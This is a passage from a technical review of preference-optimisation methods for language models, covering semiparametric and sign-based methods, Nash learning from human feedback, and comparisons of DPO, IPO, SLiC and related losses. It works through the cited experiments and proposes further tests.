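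Chen and colleagues simulated IPO's version of the process with preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several qualities. They built 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 that satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, each with four responses. Giving the current policy more weight, in the reference or in sampling, increased the oscillations in the cyclic sets and the concentration in the others. The simulations cannot measure how common cycles are among annotators, because they use preferences that Chen and colleagues made by choosing a quality at random for each pair and converting the difference in ratings into a choice probability. One pair might be compared on helpfulness and the next on verbosity, which can produce a cycle even if every rating is consistent.

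## Can a policy be learned without assuming a link function?

DPO fixes the link function before training and fits the rewards to it. Kallus's method, Semiparametric Preference Optimization (SPO), learns the link function and the rewards from the same comparisons. SPO still assumes that a single function F turns reward gaps into choice probabilities for all prompts and annotators, but F can be any increasing function.

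The developer sets a budget for the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward within it. As in DPO, that policy weights each response by e^(r/β), but β is now whatever value uses up the budget. If t is the log ratio log(π/π_ref) of A minus that of B under the best policy, then r(A) − r(B) = βt, and

P(A chosen over B) = F(βt) = G(t).

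Since F and β are unknown, G is an unknown increasing curve. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through t. If the language model can represent the best policy, some setting of its parameters produces the right t. Training can then search for the policy whose t best predicts the choices through some increasing curve.

### What the choices can and cannot determine

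Comparisons cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the width of the noise, but the policy doesn't depend on that scale if the KL budget is fixed. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A KL budget of about 0.27 then requires β = 1, and the policy produces them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. If the rewards are doubled to 4, 2 and 0, the same budget requires β = 2 and gives the same policy.

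The budget fixes only one overall scale. If the curve is unknown, an undetected distortion could also stretch large margins more than small ones, which would change the policy. The data could not rule this out if every prompt had only two possible responses.

A third response helps because margins add. In the earlier example, 74 per cent of annotators choose A over B, 74 per cent choose B over C, and 98 per cent choose A over C. Since the curve is increasing, the two 74 per cent majorities represent equal margins, and the margin of A over C is their sum. A 98 per cent majority therefore represents twice the margin of a 74 per cent one, whereas under DPO it would represent 3.7 times the margin. The same ratio of two holds for every prompt that shares the curve.

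One set of three responses is rarely enough to determine the margins. For example, margins of 1, 1.1 and 2.1 fit shares of 74, 80 and 95 per cent, but so do margins of 1, 5 and 6. Kallus therefore requires the margins to vary enough for sets of three responses to cover a whole range of values. Any distortion m of the margins must then satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) throughout that range, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines through zero. Such a line changes only the scale of the margins, which the budget fixes.

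The requirement applies to the pairs that annotators could have seen, so a dataset with one pair per prompt can meet it if both responses are random draws from a varied policy. But no prompt then has three compared responses, so the model has to use similar prompts to infer how margins add.

### Three ways to fit the policy

For each candidate policy, the first algorithm, profiled SPO (PSPO), finds the increasing curve that gives the recorded choices the highest likelihood. It sorts the comparisons by t and labels each one 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Wherever the sequence falls, it averages neighbouring values until the sequence no longer falls. For example, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, which is the best-fitting increasing curve. In practice, training alternates between fitting the curve and adjusting the policy for several steps with the curve fixed.

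Kallus proves that PSPO's policy approaches the best one as data accumulate, but does not establish how fast. A curve made of flat steps provides little gradient for the optimiser to follow, so in the language-model experiment PSPO smooths the steps and mixes in 5 per cent of the logistic curve.

Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) replaces the stepped curve with a smooth estimate. It estimates the choice rate at a given margin by averaging the outcomes of comparisons with similar margins, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then puts this rate into the log loss and adjusts the policy. The method is called orthogonalised because, with this loss, small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy near the right answer. If the policy class has limited complexity and the curve is smooth enough, the policy's error is roughly proportional to one over the square root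 of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

OSPO doesn't force its curve to increase, so reversing the sign of every margin reverses the fitted curve and leaves the loss unchanged. Training could therefore end with a policy that favours the worst responses. This can be fixed after training by checking whether larger margins go with more wins, and reversing the sign if they don't.

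Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link function by comparing preference records in pairs. Let z₁ and z₂ be the margins by which the chosen responses in two records outscore the rejected ones. For a symmetric link, RSPO counts an error when z₁ + z₂ is negative. Margins of 3 and −1 are acceptable, because people sometimes choose the lower-scored response when the scores are close, but margins of 1 and −3 count as an error. The shape of the link doesn't matter because RSPO uses only the ordering of the margins.

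Avoiding nuisance estimates can require much more data. Kallus gives an example with a very flexible policy class. Under the proven rates, halving OSPO's error would take 16 times as many comparisons, and halving RSPO's would take 4,096 times as many.

Error counts have no useful gradient, so the practical version of RSPO, which Kallus calls pairs-of-pairs DPO, replaces them with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−(z₁ + z₂))), where z₁ and z₂ are the margins of the chosen responses over the rejected ones in two comparisons. The logistic loss brings back the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose annotators choose the first response with odds a in one comparison and b in the other, and the policy's margins for those responses are u and v. Among records where the first responses both won or both lost, the odds that both won are ab to one, and the loss depends only on u + v. Among the other records, the odds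 that the first response won in the first comparison and lost in the second are a/b to one, and the loss depends only on u − v. The expected loss is therefore lowest when u + v = ln(ab) and u − v = ln(a/b), which gives u = ln a and v = ln b. These margins also minimize DPO's expected loss, so with unlimited data and a flexible policy, pairs-of-pairs DPO is no more robust to a wrong link than DPO.

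### SPO against DPO

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices whose link could be moved away from the logistic curve. The rate of choosing the response with the higher reward was

½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the reward gap and s is the shift. This is how annotators would choose if half of them favoured the left-hand response by s units of reward and the other half favoured the right-hand one. At s = 0 the curve is logistic. At s = 1.5 it is almost flat around zero:

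| Reward gap | Share choosing the better response, s = 0 | Share, s = 1.5 | DPO's best margin, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 2 | almost 100% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

With the shifted link, doubling the reward gap from 1 to 2 multiplies DPO's margin by more than 11.

Each of the 1,000 runs used 1,000 comparisons among ten actions, a small neural network as the policy, and a KL budget of 0.2. All methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift grew, average reward fell for both DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO, though it fell somewhat less for pairs-of-pairs DPO at small shifts. OSPO did best at every shift. PSPO's average reward was lower than OSPO's but hardly changed as the shift grew.

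The scale of the rewards may explain OSPO's lead at s = 0. The rewards were ten times the log ratios of a hidden teacher policy, so DPO had to learn margins 40 times the teacher's to match the choices, while OSPO could match the choices at any scale. The shape of the link cannot explain the lead, because DPO's link was correct at s = 0.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored them. Kallus then simulated choices from the score gaps, using the same kind of shifted link, trained each method on the choices alone, and measured the average score at a KL budget of 0.5. The methods performed similarly under the logistic link, but DPO fell behind as the shift grew. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable alternative here, while PSPO and OSPO were noisy.

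These results are weak evidence for learning the link. There were only four replications, each evaluated on 64 prompts. The default run had 100 steps with four comparisons each, so it used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. The most stable alternative has the same population minimiser as DPO, so its advantage must come from limited data, a limited policy or the course of training. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively and presents the experiments as a proof of concept.

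SPO requires extra work during and after training. OSPO kept a memory of up to 4,096 past comparisons for its regression, and PSPO recomputed its curve every 50 steps. After training, the developer has to adjust β to meet the budget. The language-model experiment did this by mixing the trained model's next-token scores with the reference model's, which requires running both models whenever the system writes a response. The mixture only approximates the intended policy and works best when the two models are close.

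The shared curve remains the strongest assumption about people. If choices are noisier on questions of taste than on questions of fact, no single G fits both. Kallus also considers a weaker model, in which the noise can vary from pair to pair as long as people choose the better response in every pair more than half the time. The data then identify only the sign of each margin, which is usually not enough to find the best policy within a KL budget.

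### Moving with the majority

A sign can still show which way to improve a policy. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, build an algorithm on this idea. It never estimates a reward gap, and repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change v to the policy's parameters.
2. Generate outputs from the original policy and from the changed one.
3. Ask annotators which outputs are better, and take a majority vote.
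4. Move the parameters a set distance along v if the changed policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

Let g be the gradient of the average reward with respect to the parameters, and let v have independent standard normal entries. The average of sign(g · v)v is about 0.8g/‖g‖, so a single step may point far from g, but the steps on average point in its direction. The algorithm therefore increases the reward without needing the length of g. Unlike DPO and SPO, it maximises the reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

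Zhang and Ying assume that the link function is increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero. They prove that the algorithm then approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves the reward, but which may not be the best policy. How close the algorithm gets to a stationary point depends on the number of rounds, the number of votes per round, and how well annotators can tell two policies apart by their outputs.

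The last condition can fail even if every annotator always picks the output with the higher reward. In an example by Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise has a one-in-five chance of earning 5 and a four-in-five chance of earning nothing. The second policy is better because its average reward is 1 + ε. But if ε is 0.1, it wins only 28 per cent of the comparisons, and a majority vote picks the worse policy. In this example, the vote reliably picks the better policy only when ε exceeds 0.375, or 0.277 if annotators instead follow Bradley–Terry.

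This problem disappears with a linear link, because the average choice rate then depends only on the average reward gap. With a nonlinear link, annotators would have to judge the average quality of large batches of outputs, which Zhang and Ying acknowledge may be too difficult for people.

Their main tests used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, controlled by networks with about 6,000 parameters. In each of 1,000 rounds, 101 simulated evaluators compared one pair of runs. Their true link was either logistic or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Online DPO, reward-model RLHF and ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, all assumed a logistic link. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever random variant the evaluators prefer, assumed none. The table gives the average final reward over 50 runs:

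| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| RLHF with a reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

The comparison with ZPG best isolates the effect of assuming a link function, because ZPG also tries random changes to the policy but uses the logistic curve to convert vote shares into reward gaps. ZPG scored slightly higher than Sign-SZPO when the logistic curve was correct. When the curve was wrong, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. DPO's much lower scores mostly have another cause, since they were also low when the curve was correct.

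The wrong link function does not account for all of the lost points. The evolution strategy assumes no link function, yet it lost 415 points on Hopper. The linear evaluators were also a third less sensitive to small reward gaps on HalfCheetah and a fifth less sensitive on Hopper, which makes learning harder for any method.

Sign-SZPO cannot learn from an existing dataset, because every round needs new judgements of the current policy and its variant. The number of rounds must also increase in proportion to the number of parameters to keep the optimisation part of the error bound constant, so a model the size of Qwen3-0.6B would need about 100,000 times as many rounds as these robots. The bound may be too pessimistic, since Zhang and Ying cite work that fine-tuned language models with similar random changes, but those methods could measure the loss directly.

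### Preferences without utilities

SPO and Sign-SZPO still rely on rewards, so, like every method with a link function, they cannot represent cyclic preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this imposed transitivity as the decisive disadvantage of link functions.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces rewards with a preference model that takes the prompt and both responses as input and estimates the choice probability η directly. Training uses log loss, which is strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a flexible model the estimate is correct for every pair, whatever pattern the probabilities form. The estimate also doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards do when the Bradley–Terry model is false.

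Without rewards, the developer needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that an annotator prefers their response. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. One always exists, although it may have to choose randomly among several responses. For example, if two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the equilibrium policy produces each response one third of the time.

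To keep the policy near the reference, Munos and colleagues subtract τ times the KL divergence from each player's payoff. The equilibrium is then unique, and weights each response by e^(w/τ), where w is its win rate against the policy's own output. IPO's best policy has the same form, except that w is the win rate against a fixed set of opponents. The difference matters in the earlier example in which 60 per cent of annotators choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 99 per cent choose B over C. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the two policies are:

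| Method | Opponents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | all three responses equally | 34% | 64% | 2% |
| Nash learning | the policy's own responses | 64% | 31% | 5% |

In Nash learning, B's many wins over C count for little, because the policy rarely produces C, so A comes first, as majorities prefer.

Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium policy reflects diverse preferences better than one that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward. Their example has three nearly equal groups of annotators. One always chooses B over A, another A over C, and the third C over B, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, A has the highest reward, and maximising that reward produces only A. The equilibrium policy still produces each response about a third of the time. But this contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty.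 If the first group makes up 31.3 per cent of annotators, the three rewards differ by at most 0.04, and DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference would also produce each response about a third of the time.

Policies that repeatedly train against themselves can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Nash-MD trains against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, which makes the latest policy converge without storing earlier ones. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ at 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 would take about 80,000 steps.

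That proof covers policies with a separate number for each response. For neural networks, Munos and colleagues report an experiment on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The judge preferred the best-performing Nash-MD policy to one trained by RLHF 59.8 per cent of the time. Against the same RLHF policy, it preferred the policy trained by pure self-play 48.9 per cent of the time and the one trained against the fixed starting policy 14.8 per cent of the time. The choice of training opponent therefore made a large difference. The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because the two approaches used different learned models and the researchers didn't tune the methods thoroughly.

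Nash learning needs more judgements than a reward model. Scoring 64 responses with a reward model takes 64 evaluations, but comparing every pair with a preference model takes 2,016. Training also needs new responses as the policy changes, and something to judge them. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), the largest run of a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator for six rounds. In tasks with many steps, giving up rewards need not make the problem fundamentally harder. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and with preferences over individual states and actions, the time needed to find an exactly optimal policy still grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

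Learning without a link function also requires more data. With a known link and correct rewards, 49 well-measured comparisons can connect 50 responses and predict the other 1,176 pairs. In a general preference model, how people choose between A and B and between B and C doesn't determine how they choose between A and C, so the model must be trained on that pair or generalise from similar ones.

Nash learning also optimizes how often a response wins rather than how much better it is. In Zhang and Ying's example, annotators usually prefer the output of the policy that always earns a reward of 1, so Nash learning would favour it over the policy with the higher average reward. Zhang and Ying regard this as a loss of performance, but their objection holds only if people's choices reflect a common reward, which Nash learning was designed not to assume.

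## Do losses with a coherent choice model train better language models?

Learning the link function, or doing without one, requires more data or new judgements, so most developers still use a direct loss with a fixed link. Experiments so far do not show that a likelihood loss such as DPO beats an order-only loss such as SLiC when both are well tuned, as we would expect if a coherent choice model improved training.

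### Six loss shapes

Tang and colleagues trained policies with six losses on the same implicit reward. Earlier sections covered five of them: DPO's logistic loss, the hinge loss, the squared loss (z − 1)², the exponential loss and the Savage loss. The sixth is a truncated squared loss, which equals the squared loss when the margin z is below 1 and is zero otherwise.

The first experiment used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to relabel a public dataset of summaries and to judge the results, so training and testing had the same "annotator". Small T5 models were trained with each loss at values of β from 0.01 to 100, and their checkpoints were compared with a strong policy trained against the same judge. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference. The best checkpoints for all six losses had similar win rates against the strong policy, all below 15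 per cent, at a similar KL divergence.

The losses did need different values of β. The squared and truncated losses did best with β near 1, and the others mostly with β near 10. Part of the reason is the ratio φ″(0)/|φ′(0)|, which sets how strongly a loss holds the policy near the reference for a given β. It is 1 for the squared, truncated and exponential losses, ½ for DPO and Savage loss, and 0 for the hinge loss. The ratio can't be the whole reason, because the exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss but needed a different β. The squared and truncated losses are the only two that have a ratio of 1 and also stop pushing the margin up once it reaches 1.

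This pull towards the reference also differs from the KL penalty it stands in for. Tang and colleagues show that both penalise squared differences in log ratios, but the KL penalty uses the policy's own responses, while the loss uses the responses in the dataset. When β was small, the two measures diverged during training.

A second experiment used the original human labels and asked PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 2,000 texts. All six policies had β = 0.1. The table averages each loss's win rates against the other five:

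| Loss | Grade | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, as in IPO | probability-recovering | 51.4% |
| Savage | probability-recovering | 51.0% |
| Exponential | probability-recovering | 50.4% |
| Logistic, as in DPO | likelihood | 48.6% |
| Hinge, as in SLiC | order-only | 48.0% |
| Truncated squared | probability-recovering | 47.6% |

A single win rate on 2,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, not counting variation between training runs. The squared loss came first and the truncated loss came last, although both have the same best margin for every pair on which annotators disagree. DPO and the hinge loss tied.

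### Curvature and data coverage

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, explain why losses with equally good population minimisers might still perform differently. Their standard is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and they ask how far from it another policy can be if its expected loss is ε above the minimum.

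Near the minimum, an error of δ in the margin adds at least ½cδ² to the loss, where c is the curvature. If the average loss is within ε of its minimum, the mean squared error in the margins is therefore at most 2ε/c. This bound applies to responses in the dataset, but the ideal policy may favour others. A coverage constant C limits how much larger the squared error can be on the ideal policy's responses. For small ε, the bound on the KL divergence between the trained and ideal policies grows in proportion to √(Cε/c).

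Multiplying a loss by ten raises both ε and c tenfold, so how c changes with the margin matters more than its absolute size. The squared loss (z − 1)² has curvature 2 at every margin. DPO's curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.16 at the best margin for an 80 per cent majority and 0.01 at the best margin for a 99 per cent majority. Under DPO, the same small excess loss therefore allows much larger errors on lopsided pairs than on evenly split ones.

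The bound assumes that the ideal policy exists, which requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold for DPO and a linear choice model to hold for IPO. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the linear model is less realistic. In their theory, IPO's squared loss has the better curvature and DPO's logistic loss has the better choice model, but they don't establish which advantage is larger.

One experiment compared DPO and IPO by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge. Both losses improved the model at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed near its best level. DPO drove down the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, but IPO did so only mildly.

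This is good evidence that the squared loss is more stable over a long run, but weaker evidence that IPO is the better method, because stopping DPO at its peak would have avoided the collapse. The search also covered only three values of β, and DPO did best at the lowest, 0.1, so its best value may be below that.

Neither policy ended with believable choice probabilities. In the last batch of training, DPO's average log ratio difference was 73, a margin of 7.3, which implies that about one annotator in 1,500 would disagree. IPO's difference was 4.7 with β at 0.5, a margin of 2.3, which its linear function converts to 167 per cent of annotators agreeing.

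Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *RainbowPO*. When they tuned DPO and IPO separately, DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. They therefore kept the logistic loss in their combined method, which raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9 to 51.7 per cent. They added length normalisation, a different reference policy and a scaling factor for each prompt, all of which change how the policy produces the margin.

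### Same choice model, different results

Bregman Preference Optimization allows a cleaner comparison because all its losses imply the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with the same β, learning rate and batch size for each loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset and with the starting model's. Higher entropy means more varied output.

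| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| e^(−z) − z | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| e^(−2z) − 2e^z | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| Scaled family, λ = 1.2 | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

All four losses share a population minimiser, so any real differences between the rows must come from limited data, the limits of the model or the course of training. With one vote per pair, much depends on how hard each record pulls its margin upwards. DPO and the scaled loss start with the same pull, but by a margin of 3, DPO's has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, while that of the scaled loss with λ = 1.2 has grown 18-fold. For a consistent set of records, only the clipping that Kim and colleagues added at a margin of 4.6 stops this pull.

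The size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4 judged 100 prompts, each in both orders, which gives the win rate a standard error of 3.5 to 5 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also tried eight values of λ, and the reported benefit is for the one with the highest win rate. The eight win rates ranged from 46 to 57 per cent and averaged 51.8. But they rise and fall fairly smoothly as λ increases, which suggests that some of the benefit is real.

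Two results suggest how noisy the win rates are. At λ = 1, the scaled loss is the unscaled loss, e^(−2z) − 2e^z, divided by eight, so both have the same minimiser, choice model and relative weights. The scaled loss had a win rate of 56.5 per cent, and the unscaled loss had 50.5 per cent. The optimiser, RMSprop, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which should largely cancel a constant factor. The six-point gap may therefore come mostly from sampling error or details of the training code.

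The gain was larger when GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, summarized Reddit posts. Summaries from the model trained with the scaled loss beat the preferred summaries in 61 per cent of comparisons, while those from the DPO model did so in 47 per cent. But this result used λ = −0.5, which did no better than DPO on dialogue. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the logistic loss in SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 53.7 to 55.9 per cent, though the 53.7 per cent comes from the original SimPO study, not a new run.

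### Calibrated rewards and calibrated probabilities

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use "calibration" to mean that implicit rewards should have the right scale, rather than that predicted choice probabilities should match people's choices. Write s for a response's log ratio, log(π/π_ref). Cal-DPO applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two values of s and adds

(s(chosen) − 1/(2β))² + (s(rejected) + 1/(2β))².

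The added terms give each response a target of its own, whereas DPO constrains only the difference.

They also change the choice model. If both log ratios can move freely, the best ones are equal and opposite, and their difference z satisfies

σ(z) + z = η + (2η − 1)/β.

With β at 0.1 and η at 0.8, z is 5.80. The logistic curve converts this to 99.7 per cent, while the true figure is 80. For small β, z dominates the left-hand side, and the implied link is close to ½ + βz/2, which is IPO's straight line with τ = β/2. Cal-DPO therefore still recovers η for a single pair, but through a link quite unlike the Bradley–Terry curve that Xiao and colleagues assume. Their proof that Cal-DPO leads to the same policy as RLHF uses the true rewards as targets. With preference data, they replace those rewards with ½ for the winning response and −½ for the losing one, so the proof no longer applies.

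"Cal-DPO: Calibrated Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" reports results for a Zephyr model with 7 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 28.1 per cent, DPO 21.8 and Cal-DPO 34.9. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the scores were 3.2, 10.5 and 21.7 per cent. The implicit rewards of chosen responses fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO. A fall in the probability of correct solutions would plausibly hurt mathematics especially, so the results support fixing the level of each response's implicit reward. They aren't evidence that a more accurate choice model helps, since a hinge loss that uses only the order of the responses scored 33.7 per cent on GSM8K without any calibration term.

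### Win rate as the target

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) object to using likelihood as a target at all. Developers want responses that people prefer, and a policy can assign accurate probabilities to recorded choices without producing such responses.

They ask what score a policy could sensibly receive from preferences alone, and impose two conditions. First, if there is one prompt, and the policy and its opponent each always give one response, the score must be an increasing function h of the probability that people choose the policy's response. Second, a policy that follows one policy 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent of the time must get the weighted average of their scores, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Any policy is a mixture of fixed responses, so a score that meets both conditions must be the average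 of h(choice probability) over prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

The theorem relies heavily on the averaging condition, which rules out any credit for variety because a policy that alternates between two responses can never score above the better of them. The theorem does not specify h. Choosing log odds for h gives RLHF under Bradley–Terry, as it does for Ψ in Azar and colleagues' objectives.

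The choice of h also determines whether a developer still needs a choice model. Counting votes is enough to estimate the ordinary win rate, because each vote is an unbiased estimate of it. Counting doesn't work for an average of log odds, because a single vote has log odds of plus or minus infinity. That average requires an estimate of η for each pair, which a strictly proper loss provides.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.10 each and C a probability of 0.80, and annotators compare only A and B. Suppose C loses to each of the others 90 per cent of the time. Changing the policy's probabilities to 0.04 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.95 for C, with β at 1, lowers DPO's expected loss from 0.693 to its minimum of 0.500, but the policy's win rate against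 the reference policy falls from 50 to 44 per cent. Collecting new comparisons between responses sampled from the policy would help in this case, but Zhang and Ranganath show that even with such comparisons, a lower loss can go with a lower win rate.

Optimising win rate directly worked less well in practice than in theory. Pythia-2.8B was trained on two dialogue datasets, and an "oracle" model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The 72 settings varied h, the strength of the KL penalty and the source of the choice probabilities, and no option was consistently better. RLHF, one of the methods that optimise win rate directly, fell well short of the win rates its objective should allow.

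Even exact choice probabilities didn't help. On Anthropic's data, with the log odds as h, the oracle's own probabilities gave win rates of 42 to 55 per cent over the starting model. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward model gave 55 to 70 per cent and did better at every penalty strength on both datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice model, because the Bradley–Terry version scored each response by itself, while the oracle version compared it with one other response drawn at random, which makes the training signal noisier.

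Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well a model is optimised matters more than which objective is chosen, since training loss predicted win rate better than any of the three options did. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the training loss in these methods is a penalty minus a transformed win rate. The poor results with exact probabilities are stronger evidence for their conclusion.

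### What a benchmark can detect

The table compares one loss from each grade on several benchmarks. The first two rows give win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset. The AlpacaEval 2 rows give length-controlled win rates that Kim and colleagues took from the SimPO study. In that study, SLiC had an added fine-tuning term and no reference policy.

| Benchmark and source | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
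|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Xiao and colleagues | 57.6% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| Anthropic dialogue, Xiao and colleagues | 59.4% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| GSM8K, Xiao and colleagues | 21.8% | 27.1% | 33.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.2% | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 11.8% | 10.9% |

DPO leads in four rows, but small differences in such tables are unreliable. With the same base model and dialogue data, and GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 59.4 per cent of the time in Xiao and colleagues' tests and 48.5 per cent in Kim and colleagues' tests. That 11-point gap is larger than the improvement over DPO that either group reports on this measure. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gap is due to chance, but they are scarce. Zhou and colleagues averaged two runs in a toy experiment, and Kallus's test on Qwen3 had four.

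Results from a single judge also reflect that judge's biases. Zhao, Winata and colleagues cite a finding that models' win rates in one automated evaluation correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their responses. A loss that lengthens answers could therefore win on such a benchmark whether or not it implies a coherent model of human choice.

Even a perfect judge would barely notice the difference between policies trained with a coherent loss and an order-only one. With β at 0.1, DPO and the hinge loss both produce policies that almost always choose the response 80 per cent of annotators prefer. The policies differ most on close pairs. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one response and both responses start out equally likely, the DPO policy produces the preferred one 60 per cent of the time and the hinge policy practically always does. Against an opponent that always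 gives the other response, their win rates are 50.6 and 51.0 per cent. A researcher would need over 100,000 such prompts for this gap to reach two standard errors. Tuning β separately for each loss makes the difference even harder to detect.

A test of coherence would compare predicted choice probabilities with actual ones. Researchers could take 200 prompts with three responses each and collect 100 independent votes on every pair. They would train a model with each loss on single votes from the same population on other prompts, using the same starting model, the same number of tuning runs and several random seeds. They would then use each loss's own link function to convert its margins into predicted vote shares. With an 80 per cent majority, the vote share for one pair has a standard error of four percentage points, but averaging over 16 pairs with similar predictions would reduce it to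 about one.

Researchers could next fit a free increasing curve from margins to votes on half of the prompts and repeat the comparison on the other half. If the errors disappear, the margins were right and the link function was wrong. Any errors that remain come from the margins, and no link function would fix them. Order-only losses have no link function, so they could be included only at this second stage.

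Testing whether coherence also improves the policy requires simulated annotators with known utilities. One population would choose according to the logistic curve and the other according to a straight line. Researchers would train policies with DPO and IPO on each population's choices, then compare the true utility of the responses at the same KL divergence. If the choice model matters, DPO should give higher utility on the first population and IPO on the second. If one loss does better on both, its advantage must come from something else, such as curvature. Adding the loss e^(−z) − z, which shares DPO's link but weights records differently, would show how much utility can differ between two losses that imply the same choice model.
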